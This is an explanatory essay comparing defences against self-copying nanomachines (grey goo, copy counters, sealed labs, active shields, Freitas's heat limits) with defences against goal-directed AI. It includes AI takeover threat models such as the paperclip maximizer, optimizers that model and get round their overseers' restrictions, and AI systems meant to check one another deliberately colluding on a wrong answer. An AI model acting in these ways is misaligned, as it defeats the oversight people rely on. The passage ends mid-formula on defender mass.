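# Defences against mindless replicators and defences against intelligent optimizers

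## Two kinds of threat and the defences proposed for each

Since the 1980s, discussions of how a technology might escape human control have centred on two kinds of machine. One is a self-copying machine, which takes apart whatever it touches and builds copies of itself from the pieces. The other is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that has a goal and works out how to reach it. If a self-copying machine meets a locked door, it gets through only if it can take the door apart. An AI system can compare different ways of getting through, such as forcing the door, climbing through a window, getting the key from the person who holds it, or waiting until somebody opens the door.

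K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) described the danger from self-copying machines and a group of defences against it. Over the following decades, much of the worry shifted from such machines to AI, and the favoured defence shifted from containing and policing the dangerous system towards designing its aims.

### Molecular nanotechnology and grey goo

Much nanotechnology has no connection with runaway machines. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, points out that carbon nanotubes, DNA origami (strands of DNA that fold into chosen shapes) and scanning tunneling microscopes all count as nanotechnology, although none of them can be used to manufacture large objects under a program's control. Molecular nanotechnology is Drexler's narrower proposal to build objects by mechanically placing molecules with atomic precision.

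An assembler is a hypothetical molecular machine that builds structures, possibly including more assemblers, under programmed control. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid or gas and react where they happen to collide, whereas an assembler would hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot. The physicist Mark Gubrud, whom the survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes, compares an assembler to an enzyme, since both bring the reactant to the site of the reaction. Unlike an enzyme, it would take new instructions. Drexler did not claim that assemblers could build everything.

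A replicator is anything that copies itself from materials around it, such as a bacterium. An assembler on its own is not a replicator. Besides building arms, a machine replicator would need a set of instructions, a device to read them, equipment to prepare raw materials and probably a small computer. Drexler's parts list, as given in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, totals fewer than 150 million atoms, about 100 million of them in the computer. He assumed a billion to leave a margin for error. At a million atoms per second, a machine that size would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about the time a bacterium takes under good conditions.

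A self-replicating machine's instructions matter as much as its arms. The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out the logic of self-replication long before, using a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell changes state according to its own state and those of its neighbours. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) restates his construction, in which a machine takes in a description, builds what it specifies, and copies the description. If the machine is given a description of itself, it produces a second machine with its own copy of the description, ready to do the same. Everything one machine passes on to the next is in that description, so later machines would inherit an error made in copying it.

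Grey goo is Drexler's name for replicating machines that consume the living world. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) reprints the passage in which artificial "bacteria" that can live on anything spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, calls this process global ecophagy, the eating of the global environment. The replicators need not be grey or gooey. Drexler chose the name to make the point that a replicator could outcompete every living thing without being valuable, and could be less inspiring than a species of crabgrass.

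No free-living machine replicator exists, and nobody is close to building one. The magazine *Chemistry World* found no sign of Drexler's vision three decades after *Nanosystems*, his 1992 technical book. *Nanotechnology* (1995), an online notebook entry by an early admirer of *Engines of Creation*, similarly reports in a July 2026 postscript that molecular technology keeps improving, but along wetter and more random lines than rigid machines built atom by atom.

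The closest laboratory work to a molecular replicator is mechanosynthesis, in which an operator makes chemical bonds by pushing molecules together at chosen positions. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reports doing this at four degrees above absolute zero. The operators brought a prepared spot on a silicon surface up against a tool molecule carrying a pair of carbon atoms, then pulled back, leaving the pair on the silicon. Each tool molecule supplies only one pair, so they moved to a fresh one for each placement. The basic step succeeded in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 percent. At that rate, nine placements in a row would all succeed only slightly more than half the time. The largest pattern was an X of nine pairs, or eighteen atoms, while the simplest replicator that Freitas considers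 has some 70 million atoms.

Whether assemblers are possible at all has also long been disputed. According to Chemistry World, the chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that their fingers would be too "fat", bulkier than the structures they were making, and too "sticky" to let go of the atoms they held. There is now a little evidence on stickiness. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) pressed a carbon-carrying tool against bare silicon. It left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 trials, and in many of the others it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. They then replaced the germanium atom at the tool's core with carbon and shortened its legs, and the new tool removed silicon in all 163 trials. So chemists can choose, at least for some steps on one surface, whether a tool lets go or holds on. This answers a small part of Smalley's objection, but a self-copying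 machine is still very far off.

### What doubling does

Suppose all the same that somebody released one. Freitas puts the mass of a minimal replicator at 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg and the carbon in all living things at 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg. Carbon is the natural measure because the machines he has in mind would consist largely of diamond-like material, and because living matter is far richer in carbon than rock is and supplies energy as well. If every machine builds one copy and then both go on copying, the total mass after *n* rounds is

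M(n) = 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ × 2ⁿ kg.

The biosphere's carbon outweighs the first machine by a factor of about 6.5 × 10³², or roughly 2¹⁰⁹. Real machines would not be pure carbon, so the same amount of carbon would allow another doubling or two. Starting from one microscopic machine, it would therefore take about 110 doublings to use up the biosphere's carbon.

The early rounds would be easy to miss. The machines need 59 doublings to reach a total weight of one kilogram and another 50 to take up all the carbon. Nine doublings before the end, they still hold only about 0.2 percent of it. With Drexler's copying time of 1,000 seconds, they reach one kilogram after about 16 hours and finish 14 hours later. The size of the first machine hardly matters, since starting with Drexler's billion-atom version would save fewer than four doublings. The total time is proportional to the copying time, so at 100 seconds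 a copy, which Freitas takes as a reasonable minimum, the whole run lasts three hours.

Freitas's own figure for that case is shorter still, about 7,600 seconds, because his formula uses powers of *e* instead of powers of two. That formula applies if each part of a half-built machine starts work as soon as it is ready. He adds that designers would usually wait for a complete machine, which gives the slower doubling.

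Growth on this scale requires every copy to find room and material to work with. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* describes a simple automaton in which a cell "infects" its neighbours with its own state, so that after *t* steps there are (t + 1)² infected cells. After 109 steps there are 12,100, compared with 6.5 × 10³² under unrestricted doubling. The doubling calculation also ignores energy, waste heat and travel, which take up most of Freitas's paper. But it contains no term for intelligence, and a replicator could grow this way without representing anything about the world it was consuming.

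### Optimizers

An optimizer is a system that searches among possible actions for those that best serve a goal. A chess program, for example, lists the legal moves, works out the positions they could lead to, scores those positions and plays the move with the best score. It can do this even in positions its programmers did not foresee. "Goal" here means only the quantity the system uses to rank its options, and implies no desire or feeling.

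A more general optimizer would choose actions in the world the way a chess program chooses moves. The usual example, which dates from the early 2000s, is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It therefore turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips or the means of making them.

That story ends much like grey goo, with the living world converted into copies of one object. A grey-goo machine consumes living things because its only construction process uses carbon, but the paperclip maximizer could choose among many methods, such as copying itself or buying a steel company, according to which would raise its score. The two categories can overlap, since an AI program that copies itself from computer to computer is a replicator and may also be an optimizer. Narrow optimizers such as chess programs are already common,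 while free-living machine replicators exist only in theory.

### Three meanings of "mindless"

It is natural to call grey goo mindless, but the word runs together three properties that can come apart.

A mindless thing acts without planning or comparing alternatives. A bacterium, for example, swims towards sugar because its receptors and motor work that way.

A mindless replicator does not model the defender, which would mean having an internal representation of whoever is trying to stop it and using that to predict what they will do. A system can plan without doing this. A car's navigation program, for example, can plan a route around a closed road, but it has no representation of the police officer who closed the road and cannot predict which one the officer will close next.

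Bacteria can change from one generation to the next, although the word "replicator" suggests something that stays the same. Copying errors make some bacteria slightly different, and when an antibiotic kills the susceptible ones, the descendants of the survivors replace them. The population becomes resistant without any bacterium planning it. Advocates of molecular nanotechnology argue that machine replicators could avoid such changes by using error correction, as computers do for stored data, to keep their instructions intact from copy to copy. Critics doubt that this control would last.

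| System | Plans | Models the defender | Changes over generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replicator with error-checked instructions | No | No | No |
| Bacterium | No | No | Yes |
| Car navigation program | Yes | No | No |
| Goal-directed AI with information about its overseers | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Person who designs and releases replicators | Yes | Yes | Can redesign them between releases |

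These differences affect what a defence has to withstand. A wall that stops an unchanging machine today will stop an identical machine tomorrow under the same conditions. A wall against bacteria must also stop variants that nobody has seen yet, though only those that inherited changes can produce. An attacker that plans and models the defender can look for weak spots before its first attempt.

A mindless replicator can be part of an intelligently planned attack, as in the last row, where a person chooses the replicator's design and when and where to use it. Drexler had intelligent enemies in mind when he designed his defences, so the proposals of the nanotechnology era were not only precautions against mindless machines.

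### The defences

Writers on nanotechnology rely on four kinds of defence. A replication limit is a built-in feature that stops a machine from copying itself freely, such as a copy counter or dependence on an artificial nutrient. An active shield, in Drexler's term, is an automated defence that seeks out and destroys dangerous replicators rather than just blocking them. An immune-system defence spreads an active shield through the whole environment to inspect, recognize and attack intruders. Physical and ecological limits do not have to be built. Shortages of energy and materials, waste heat and the resistance of living things would slow any replicator and, according to Freitas, give watchful authorities time to act.

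The three main responses to dangerous AI are containment, outside defence and alignment. Containment confines the system physically or informationally, as a sealed laboratory confines a virus. Outside defence relies on other people, institutions and machines to detect and stop any harm the system attempts. Alignment makes the system's aims and behaviour match what its makers or users intend, so that it does not seek harmful courses of action. Its forerunner was Friendly AI, the term the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used from about 2000 for AI built to be benevolent.

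Alignment partly resembles an older idea, the replication limit. Both change the dangerous thing itself before release, not its surroundings. But a replication limit such as a copy counter removes one ability that its designer can specify exactly, while alignment concerns what a system will do with all the abilities it keeps.

Any of these measures may be fixed or adaptive. A fixed defence keeps the same rules or structure whatever the attacker does, while an adaptive defence is one that its operators revise as they observe or predict new attacks. How well either works depends partly on the capability gap, which is how far the attacker exceeds the defender in speed, knowledge and planning.

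An attacker's intelligence may change the kind of defence needed, or only its strength. If it changes only the strength, foresight is one more advantage, like speed or toughness, and defenders who keep the capability gap small can meet it with better shields and closer monitoring. If it changes the kind, then beyond some point no improvement to the outer defences is enough, and safety has to come from the machine's goals, which its makers must settle before they switch it on.

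## Drexler's proposals: containment, replication limits and active shields

According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, chapter 11 of *Engines of Creation* contains the first published plan for controlling molecular replicators. Drexler addresses the plan to the "leading force", his term for whichever organisation builds the first assemblers, probably under the control of one or more governments. He asks readers to pretend that they can decide this organisation's policy and that it means well.

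Drexler's plan has two stages because he expects dangerous replicators to become possible before there is a general defence against them. He writes that a dangerous replicator will be far simpler to design than a system that can stop it, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. Engineers would also need assemblers to build the defensive system, and once they had assemblers, somebody could build dangerous replicators too. Even a careful leading force would therefore go through a period without a general defence. Drexler proposes containment and replication limits for that period, and active shields to end it.

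### Keeping simple replicators harmless

The leading force could keep its first replicators behind several walls, or in laboratories in space. Drexler sees "no great challenge" in this, because simple replicators "will have no intelligence" and nobody would have designed them to escape. He thinks machines that could not spread even if they got out would be better still.

One way to achieve this is a copy counter, which he compares to the counters in living cells. Suppose a machine's counter starts at 20, and each time it copies itself, both it and the new machine end up with a count one lower. One machine can then become at most 2²⁰ machines, or about a million. At Freitas's minimum mass for a replicator, a million of them weigh about two billionths of a gram. Using up the biosphere's carbon would take about 110 doublings, so a working counter would stop the process very early.

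Another limit is to make the machine depend on a synthetic "vitamin" that only the laboratory supplies. Once the supply runs out, the machine stops copying itself, even if other materials are plentiful. Drexler also suggests machines that work only in bizarre conditions not found outside a laboratory. Evolution has kept only cells that could survive in the wild, but engineers who start from scratch can leave out the abilities needed to survive there.

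These limits last only as long as the machine's instructions stay the same. If a copying error disabled the counter, or let the machine use some common substance in place of the vitamin, the altered machine could keep copying itself after the others had stopped. Drexler therefore wants replicators that cannot evolve. Each would carry several copies of its instructions and compare them to find errors. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given place, the chance that two are wrong there is about three in a trillion. When only one copy is wrong, the machine can correct it from the other two. He would also have the machine stop working long before it had enough damage to make a lasting mutation likely.

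As a further precaution, designers could choose instructions that a random change would ruin. Most computer programs usually fail outright when a line is altered at random, instead of working slightly differently, so natural selection has nothing to improve. Drexler expects replicators run by tiny computers to have the same handicap, but he allows that some programs are exceptions, such as the computer scientist Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, which invented and revised its own rules of thumb. So whether a replicator can evolve depends on its designers, and someone who wanted one that could evolve might be able to build it.

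### Keeping assemblers from thieves

Drexler writes that the leading force will find it easy to make replicating assemblers "useful, harmless, and stable". He calls stopping other people from stealing and abusing them "a different and greater problem", because it is "a game played against intelligent opponents". A replicator will never try to remove the counter that limits its copying, but a thief might remove it, or learn to make the vitamin the replicator needs.

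Drexler's first answer is the limited assembler, which would give people less reason to steal. It would have built-in restrictions, such as a program for making only one kind of product. It would make houses, cars or toothbrushes on request and would copy itself a fixed number of times or not at all. Reprogramming it would take special tools that only assemblers could build. If such machines made most goods cheap and plentiful, there would be less pressure to give everybody an unrestricted assembler. Drexler designed the sealed assembler laboratory for scientists and engineers, who would still need assemblers they could program freely.

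This is a device about the size of a thumb that plugs into a home computer. The user sees a simulated assembler arm on the screen, with atoms as coloured spheres, and moves the arm with a joystick. Inside the device, a small computer makes a real arm copy each movement with real molecules, and it corrects the simulation when the results differ. The real arm sits at the centre of a sphere, inside these layers:

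| Layer, from the outside in | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Sensors | Detect any attempt to remove or puncture them |
| Thick shell of diamond composite, under built-in stress | Holds in the pressure if the charge burns |
| Thermal insulator | Slows the escape of heat |
| Peppercorn-sized shell of metal and oxidizer, with electrical igniters | Destroys the contents |
| Smaller composite shell | Separates the charge from the work space |
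| More sensors | Detect anything breaking out |
| Work space, no wider than a human hair | Holds the assemblers and whatever they build |

Either set of sensors can set off the charge, so the device guards against a thief cutting in as well as a replicator cutting its way out. The charge burns in a fraction of a second and heats the contents past the melting point of any possible substance. Each sensor layer is made up of many layers, so that one can make up for a flaw in another. The work space has room for millions of assemblers but is only about a millionth the size of the machinery that guards it. *Unbounding the Future* (1991), a later book by Drexler, Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, explains why small machines are easier to contain. For a machine a thousandth of a millimetre across, a wall one centimetre thick is like a wall kilometres thick for a person.

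Drexler would let people build anything they liked in these laboratories, including voracious replicators, because only information could get out. After a public safety review, the makers of limited assemblers could program them to produce the useful designs. But a user could also design and test a destructive replicator in the laboratory and take the design away as a computer file. The file would be harmless as long as every assembler outside was limited, but anyone with an unrestricted assembler could build the replicator from it. The laboratories are therefore safe only if the leading force keeps control of unrestricted assemblers everywhere else.

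To protect that control, Drexler suggests destroying the records of how the first assemblers were developed, or dividing the work so that hardly anyone knows more than a small part of it. The first crude assemblers would rely on protein machines that would soon become obsolete, so losing their designs would slow imitators but not the leading force. He calls these measures no more than delaying tactics, because other groups would want the power that assemblers bring and would eventually get it. Only detailed policing of the whole world could prevent this, and he thinks that would be "a cure roughly as dangerous as the disease".

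People would therefore have to learn to live with replicators they could not trust. Hiding behind a wall or moving far away would be a brittle defence, since a single breach could mean disaster. A wall could keep out small replicators, but Drexler writes that "no fixed wall will be proof against large-scale, organized malice". He rejected fixed defences in 1986 because some of the opponents would be able to think. Most of the arguments about AI getting round its restrictions came long afterwards and rely on much the same reasoning.

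### Active shields

Drexler proposes active shields instead of a wall. Their machines would work somewhat like white blood cells. He holds these shields to a higher standard than ordinary engineering because they must cope with "the entire range of threats that intelligent forces can design and build", whereas a bridge has to cope with the weather and careless drivers.

Nobody could list all those threats in advance, so Drexler proposed finding them through contests. Engineers, biologists, hobbyists, hackers and automated design programs would build attackers and defenders and set them against each other inside sealed laboratories. The only rules would be the starting conditions, the laws of nature and the laboratory walls. Defenders would repair the weaknesses that successful attacks exposed, and attackers would then have to find better attacks. Drexler took the idea partly from EURISKO,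 which had evolved winning fleets for a naval war game. The most promising shields would then be tested in Earth-like environments in space. This is an adaptive defence, in the previous section's terms, but much of the adaptation happens before any real attack.

Drexler admits that nobody can yet describe the threats or the shields accurately, but he argues from precedent that success is possible. Cells use molecular machines to fight viruses, and animals use white blood cells to fight bacteria. These defenders have survived a billion years of attacks. He concedes that failures have also been common, but he takes the successes as evidence that molecular machines can defend against molecular replicators.

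Immune systems are a weaker precedent for a planetary shield than they seem. They can fail in many animals while the species carries on, and the survivors pass on whatever protected them. If a shield over the whole biosphere failed badly even once, there might be no survivors to learn from it. Such a shield would therefore have to work nearly every time, and the biological examples show only that defence often works.

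Drexler also notes that a defender on home ground has the advantages of prepared positions, stored supplies, local knowledge and plenty of allies. Similarly, an immune system that recognises a germ can call on the resources of the whole body. A shield could have the same advantages, and it could attack an enemy's stock of replicators while that stock was still small, which matters a great deal because replicators multiply by doubling.

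Drexler's most ambitious argument is that a large technical lead might let the defender build a shield against "all physically possible threats". If the defender had automated engineering systems that worked a million times faster than human engineers, and ran them for a year before anyone else had anything similar, it would have the results of a million years of engineering. He thinks it might then be able to explore the limits of the possible well enough to build such a shield.

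So Drexler assumes that the defender is much more capable than the attacker and will stay that way, because the leading force would probably use its early military advantage to stop opponents from catching up. Attackers would then have only what they could gather in secret inside territory that the shield already protected, and the shield would be more like a police force than an army. He says that the outcome of an open-ended arms race between two powers with replicating assemblers would be hard to predict. His case for active shields therefore offers little reassurance about an attacker as capable as the defender, and even less about one that is far more capable.

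In chapter 12, he discusses the political problems of getting and keeping such a lead. He rejects a worldwide ban because inspectors could not find microscopic replicators or AI software, and because small, useful advances lead from ordinary biochemistry and computing to the dangerous technologies with no obvious place to stop. He thinks a balance of power would be no better, because "a lag of a single day could be fatal" once one side has fast replicators. He concludes that the democracies should keep their lead and use the time to build shields, and he adds that nobody has suggested a plausible alternative.

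Such a lead would frighten everyone else. Drexler proposes building shields that cannot serve as ordinary weapons. His example is a missile defence in space that fires only at very large flights of missiles, whichever side launches them, and that no general controls day to day. Other countries could inspect the key designs and watch parts of the construction. This might work for missiles, which are large and few, but a shield against replicators would have to examine microscopic objects all over the world. Drexler warns in chapter 11 that states could use the same technology to fill people's surroundings with tiny surveillance devices.

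### AI systems that check one another

Chapter 11 treats AI as a danger alongside replicators. Drexler expects that AI systems working together will out-think whole societies. He writes that they might gather enough knowledge and power to displace humanity, depending on "their natures and their goals". He wants people to find ways to make such machines "law-abiding citizens".

Drexler's method comes from reliability engineering. An engineer who cannot make a perfect part uses several, so that the whole survives when one fails. His example is a suspension bridge with spare cables. Spare parts do not help if they all share a design fault, so he also recommends design diversity, which means using parts of different design for the same job. Computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, had tried this with software. Several programmers solved the same problem separately, and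 a computer ran all their programs and chose the answer by vote. A bug in one program then did no harm as long as most of the others got that case right.

Drexler applies this both within a single AI system and between systems. Within one system, some parts would generate ideas and others would discard the bad ones. Parts that rejected proposed actions on ethical grounds would serve as a conscience. He borrows from William Kornfeld and Carl Hewitt of MIT, who had proposed modelling AI programs on the scientific community, with its proposers, supporters and critics. He writes of separate systems that "we will use them to check and balance one another", as the branches of a constitutional government do. From 2019, he returned to the use of multiple, limited AI systems in much more detail.

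The built-in conscience is close to what people now call alignment, since it concerns what the system will choose to do. But Drexler writes only a few sentences about it and does not explain how to build one. He suggests that AI systems could be more reliable than people at following standards of truth and ethics, partly because they would think a million times faster and have more time for second thoughts. That extra time helps only if the second thoughts are about the right things, and a fast system with a harmful goal would have just as much of it to plan.

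Voting has a similar limit. It deals well with accidental errors because separately written programs will rarely make the same mistake in the same place. But if the systems could model one another, they might deliberately agree on a wrong answer, and adding more voters would not necessarily help.

The two halves of the chapter depend on each other. The million-year lead comes from automated engineering, which Drexler defines as a specialised form of AI. To build the shield against replicators, the leading force would first need very fast AI systems and would have to be able to trust the designs they produced. He thinks this is easier than building a trustworthy artificial person. He mentions the possibility of a computerised marketplace in which many simple programs, written by different people, sell design services to one another. No single program would need to understand the whole project,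 and the system would be hard for any group to seize. If this worked, the leading force could have superhuman engineering without a superhuman agent; otherwise, it would have to solve the AI problem before it could build the shield.

### Inherent safety

Over the next two decades, Drexler and his colleagues put more of their effort into making dangerous replicators unnecessary. Drexler and Peterson had founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare for nanotechnology. In February 1999 the institute held a workshop on safety rules in Monterey, California, whose twelve participants included Drexler and the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle. In June 2000 it published version 3.7 of the resulting Foresight Guidelines, the first to be made public.

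The central rule is that "artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". To meet it, the Foresight Institute recommends several of Drexler's earlier measures, including dependence on artificial vitamins or on a single artificial fuel. It also recommends that designers give machines an expiry date and route control signals through the whole device, so that a piece that breaks off cannot work alone. Replicating systems should also record their copying so that investigators can trace them.

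In 1986, Drexler wanted machines to find and repair errors in their instructions. In its guidelines, the Foresight Institute instead asks designers to encrypt the instructions so that any copying error scrambles them. A small error in unencrypted instructions might change one part of a machine and leave the rest working, but encryption would make the same error turn the whole decoded blueprint into nonsense, and the machine could not build a working descendant. The two methods can work together, since repair would leave few errors and encryption would stop those from being passed on to a working machine.

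Another recommendation is the broadcast architecture, in which a machine carries no complete instructions for copying itself and acts on signals from a transmitter. The operator can stop the copying by switching the transmitter off. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives an example in which tiny robotic arms on two surfaces build more arms, repeatedly doubling their number until the surfaces are full. The same doubling makes grey goo so fast, but these arms need an outside supply of ready-made parts, electrical power and instructions, so an arm that came loose could not build more arms.

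In 2004 Drexler went further and argued, in a paper with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, that manufacturers did not need self-replicating machines at all. The Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) reprints the abstract of the paper, *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. "Exponential" describes production systems that can rapidly and cheaply increase their own capacity. Early proposals relied on small self-replicating machines for this. Phoenix and Drexler replace them with a nanofactory, a fixed machine full of tiny specialised tools.

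In a nanofactory, the smallest tools join molecules into blocks, larger tools join the blocks into bigger pieces, and so on up to a finished product. Each tool does one job and, according to the Foresight Institute, would be as inert outside the factory as a light bulb out of its socket. The factory could not move about, live off natural resources or change by small mutations. Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, estimates that a ten-kilogram factory could make ten kilograms of products in a few hours or less. If those products were the parts of another factory, capacity could double quickly, but only while people supplied the chemicals and power.

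Phoenix and Drexler conclude that governments can and should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine. Under the 1986 plan, useful production and dangerous replication relied on similar machines, and safety depended on the restrictions that designers built into them. If nanofactories work as described, manufacturers have no reason to build free-living replicators, so a ban would cost industry nothing and be much easier to accept. This improves on the 1986 argument, although nobody has built a nanofactory or an assembler.

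Later in 2004 the Foresight Institute added the idea to version 4 of its guidelines, along with scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments could rate themselves from 0 to 5. A manufacturing design that makes "no use of self-replicating machines" earns points. Under the guidelines, any self-replicating machine that is built should depend on something available only where people deliberately provide it. The scores are voluntary, and the institute hoped that later versions of the guidelines would be specific enough to form the basis for law.

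Drexler came to see his early emphasis on replicators as a mistake of presentation. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, he blames a misreading of the original book for the popular belief that nanotechnology means swarms of tiny robots that eat the world. The original did describe sensibly designed replicators as "useful but harmless", as he points out, but it also contains the grey-goo passage, so readers did not invent the frightening version. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, an article for a British newspaper in June 2004, he wishes he had started using the picture of a desktop factory sooner, a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet.

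### People who build replicators on purpose

Inherent safety depends on designers wanting their machines to be safe. A company that uses nanofactories will not release grey goo by accident, but somebody who wants a free-living replicator can ignore the guidelines and try to build one. Phoenix and Drexler thought this would be very difficult and that people would have little incentive to do it. They worried more about other weapons, which would be easier to build and more likely to attract funding, and they wanted governments to treat the whole subject as a matter of military competition and arms control. In the newspaper article, Drexler also sees the chief danger in "what people choose to do with powerful new technologies" rather than in accidents.

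Regulation does not remove that danger. The Foresight Institute points out that a ban that was 99.99 percent effective would leave the technology in the hands of the 0.01 percent who ignored it. In *Unbounding the Future*, Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit had already thought it wise to assume that somebody would eventually escape the rules and make new weapons, and that the main purpose of regulation was to buy time for a defence. They wrote that building that defence would be by far the greatest challenge they had discussed.

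*Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006), the sixth draft of the guidelines, repeats the point that a sophisticated and determined adversary can get round most guidelines and built-in controls. A well-organised group of terrorists might, with considerable difficulty, build replicators that could spread in the natural environment. Jacobstein, who had led the revision of the guidelines, therefore calls for monitoring and possibly an artificial immune system that could detect and disable such machines.

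Jacobstein thinks the immune system could be attacked too. Skilled opponents might turn it against what it was protecting, as happens by accident in autoimmune disease. He recommends several layers of security and rapid, continual improvement, and he expects each side to respond to the other's latest methods, as predators and prey do. Drexler had hoped to settle that contest in advance with a million years' worth of engineering, but in Jacobstein's account the defenders have no such lead and can never stop improving their defences.

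## Physical limits and a planetary immune system, 2000 to 2006

Drexler based his case for active shields on the example of living immune systems and gave few numbers for the threat the shields would face. In April 2000, Freitas calculated how fast replicators could consume the living world when slowed by wind, chemistry, ecology and heat, and how much warning people would have. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, had just published a magazine essay about the dangers of self-copying technologies, and Freitas thought the debate needed a quantitative analysis.

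Freitas treats his figure of about 7,600 seconds for unrestrained copying as a theoretical limit, not a forecast. He also thinks machines able to eat every kind of living matter would be so hard to design that they are "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident", and that somebody would have to work towards them for a long time.

### Travel, scarce elements and regrowth

Replicators can consume only what they can reach, and a microscopic machine would travel at about the speed of the wind, some 10 metres per second. Freitas estimates that its descendants would take about 30 days to spread halfway round the world from a single starting point. Releasing machines in many places at once shortens the delay, because each population then has to cover only the gap to its neighbours. A hundred sites cut the time to three days, and a million cut it to 40 minutes. Freitas concludes that travel time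 alone does not rule out even the fastest scenarios.

Shortages of particular elements could slow copying. In the machine parts Drexler designed on paper, sulphur makes up roughly 4 to 8 percent of the weight, compared with 0.2 percent of the human body. A machine that had to collect its sulphur from living matter could take up to 41 times as long to copy itself. At that rate, 110 doublings would take about five days instead of three hours. But designers can choose other materials. One part that Freitas lists is already 91 percent carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, and he allows that a whole machine might consist almost entirely of these four elements.

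Energy is less of an obstacle, because living matter is fuel as well as raw material. The plants on a square metre of land hold about ten times the energy that eight hours of bright sunshine would deliver there. But diamond-like material stores more energy than the living matter it would come from, so the machines might have to burn some of the carbon they collected. The biosphere would lose that carbon whether it went into the air as carbon dioxide or into new machines.

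Regrowth matters when replicators consume biomass slowly. As they destroyed plants, less carbon dioxide would leave the air, and the extra carbon dioxide might make the surviving plants grow faster. A few experiments have found this effect, at least temporarily, though the results of one contradict it. Freitas uses estimates of how much carbon forests and oceans can absorb to conclude that replicators might have to remove between 0.4 and 10 percent of the world's biomass every year to outpace regrowth.

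Regrowth is a weak defence because it replaces what the machines eat but does not destroy any machines, and a population that keeps doubling would eventually pass the threshold. Living things would offer more protection if they could starve the machines by competing for the same food, but Drexler had feared replicators that could outcompete them. In a later essay, *Molecular Manufacturing*, Freitas (2006) compares new replicators to invasive species. He writes that the biosphere needs time to adapt to them, so people may have to intervene to prevent severe damage.

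### Waste heat

Freitas relies most on waste heat. The machines release heat as they take molecules apart and build new ones, and more machines release more heat. The Earth can get rid of this heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more only if its surface gets warmer. A limit on temperature therefore also limits how fast the machines can work. If they go well past that limit, the heat ruins their own food supply, because water boils at 373 K (100 °C), sugar breaks down at 433 K, and wood can catch fire at about 500 K.

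To calculate the limit, Freitas takes the last round of copying, in which machines that have already converted half the biomass consume the rest. The shortest time this round can take is

t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − P).

E is the heat that the round releases, R is the radius of the Earth, and T is the highest average surface temperature allowed. The constant σ determines how much heat a warm surface gives off, and ε, which Freitas sets at 0.97, measures how close the Earth comes to a perfect radiator. The first term in the brackets is the heat the Earth radiates at temperature T. P is the heat the Earth receives from the Sun, about 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. The difference is the heat the machines can add without raising the temperature above T.

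Freitas assumes that the machines give off 100 megajoules of heat for each kilogram they build. In his model the Earth starts at 281 K. If the machines may warm it by only 4 degrees, roughly the amount he thinks climate measurements would detect immediately, the last round takes 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months. If the temperature may rise to 300 K (27 °C), it takes about four months. These times may be twice as long as they should be, because he seems to count heat for the whole biomass, although the last round builds only half of it.

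His better-known figure for 300 K is seven months, which covers every round that heat slows down. Each of these rounds builds twice as much as the one before, with the same allowance of heat, so it takes twice as long. The earlier rounds last a half, a quarter and an eighth as long as the final one, and so on, and together they take about as long as the final round. The 20 months and the seven months are therefore not comparable, since one is a single round and the other is the whole series. Doubling Freitas's time for the last round gives the length of the whole heat-limited phase in each case:

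| Highest average surface temperature | 100 MJ per kg | 10 MJ per kg | 0.1 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12 °C) | About 3 years | About 4 months | About a day |
| 300 K (27 °C) | About 7 months | About 3 weeks | About 6 hours |
| 373 K (100 °C) | About 3 weeks | About 2 days | About half an hour |

The right-hand column uses a figure that Drexler thought possible in theory for machines that build in nearly reversible steps. Freitas points out that no existing design comes close to it. He expects the first generations of machines to be wasteful, especially if they have to digest every kind of living matter.

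Burning the entire biosphere would release about 10²³ joules, enough to warm the sea and land by only about a hundredth of a degree if the heat spread evenly through them. But the machines would be in contact with the plants they were eating, and the surrounding air conducts heat poorly. If all the heat stayed in the machines and their food, it would raise their temperature by some 5,000 degrees.

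Heat does not limit a small population, however. Machines that copy themselves every 100 seconds would reach the 300 K limit only when together they weighed about 50 million tonnes. One machine could multiply to that mass in about 95 doublings, or less than three hours, if its descendants had room and food. By then they would have converted only 0.001 percent of the biomass, with about 17 doublings left. Most of the seven months of warning would therefore come after the population was enormous, unless somebody had noticed it earlier by other means.

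### Detecting early and overwhelming the attacker

Freitas proposes detecting the machines early and attacking them with overwhelming numbers. He says defenders have three advantages while the attacking machines are still multiplying. Defenders can build and position their own machines in advance. Those machines only have to fight, whereas the attackers also have to copy themselves. And wrecking a complicated machine usually takes less effort than building one; a small missile, for example, can sink a large ship.

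He states the condition for holding an attack steady as

mass of defenders ≥ (time to destroy one attacker ÷ copying time) × mass of attackers.

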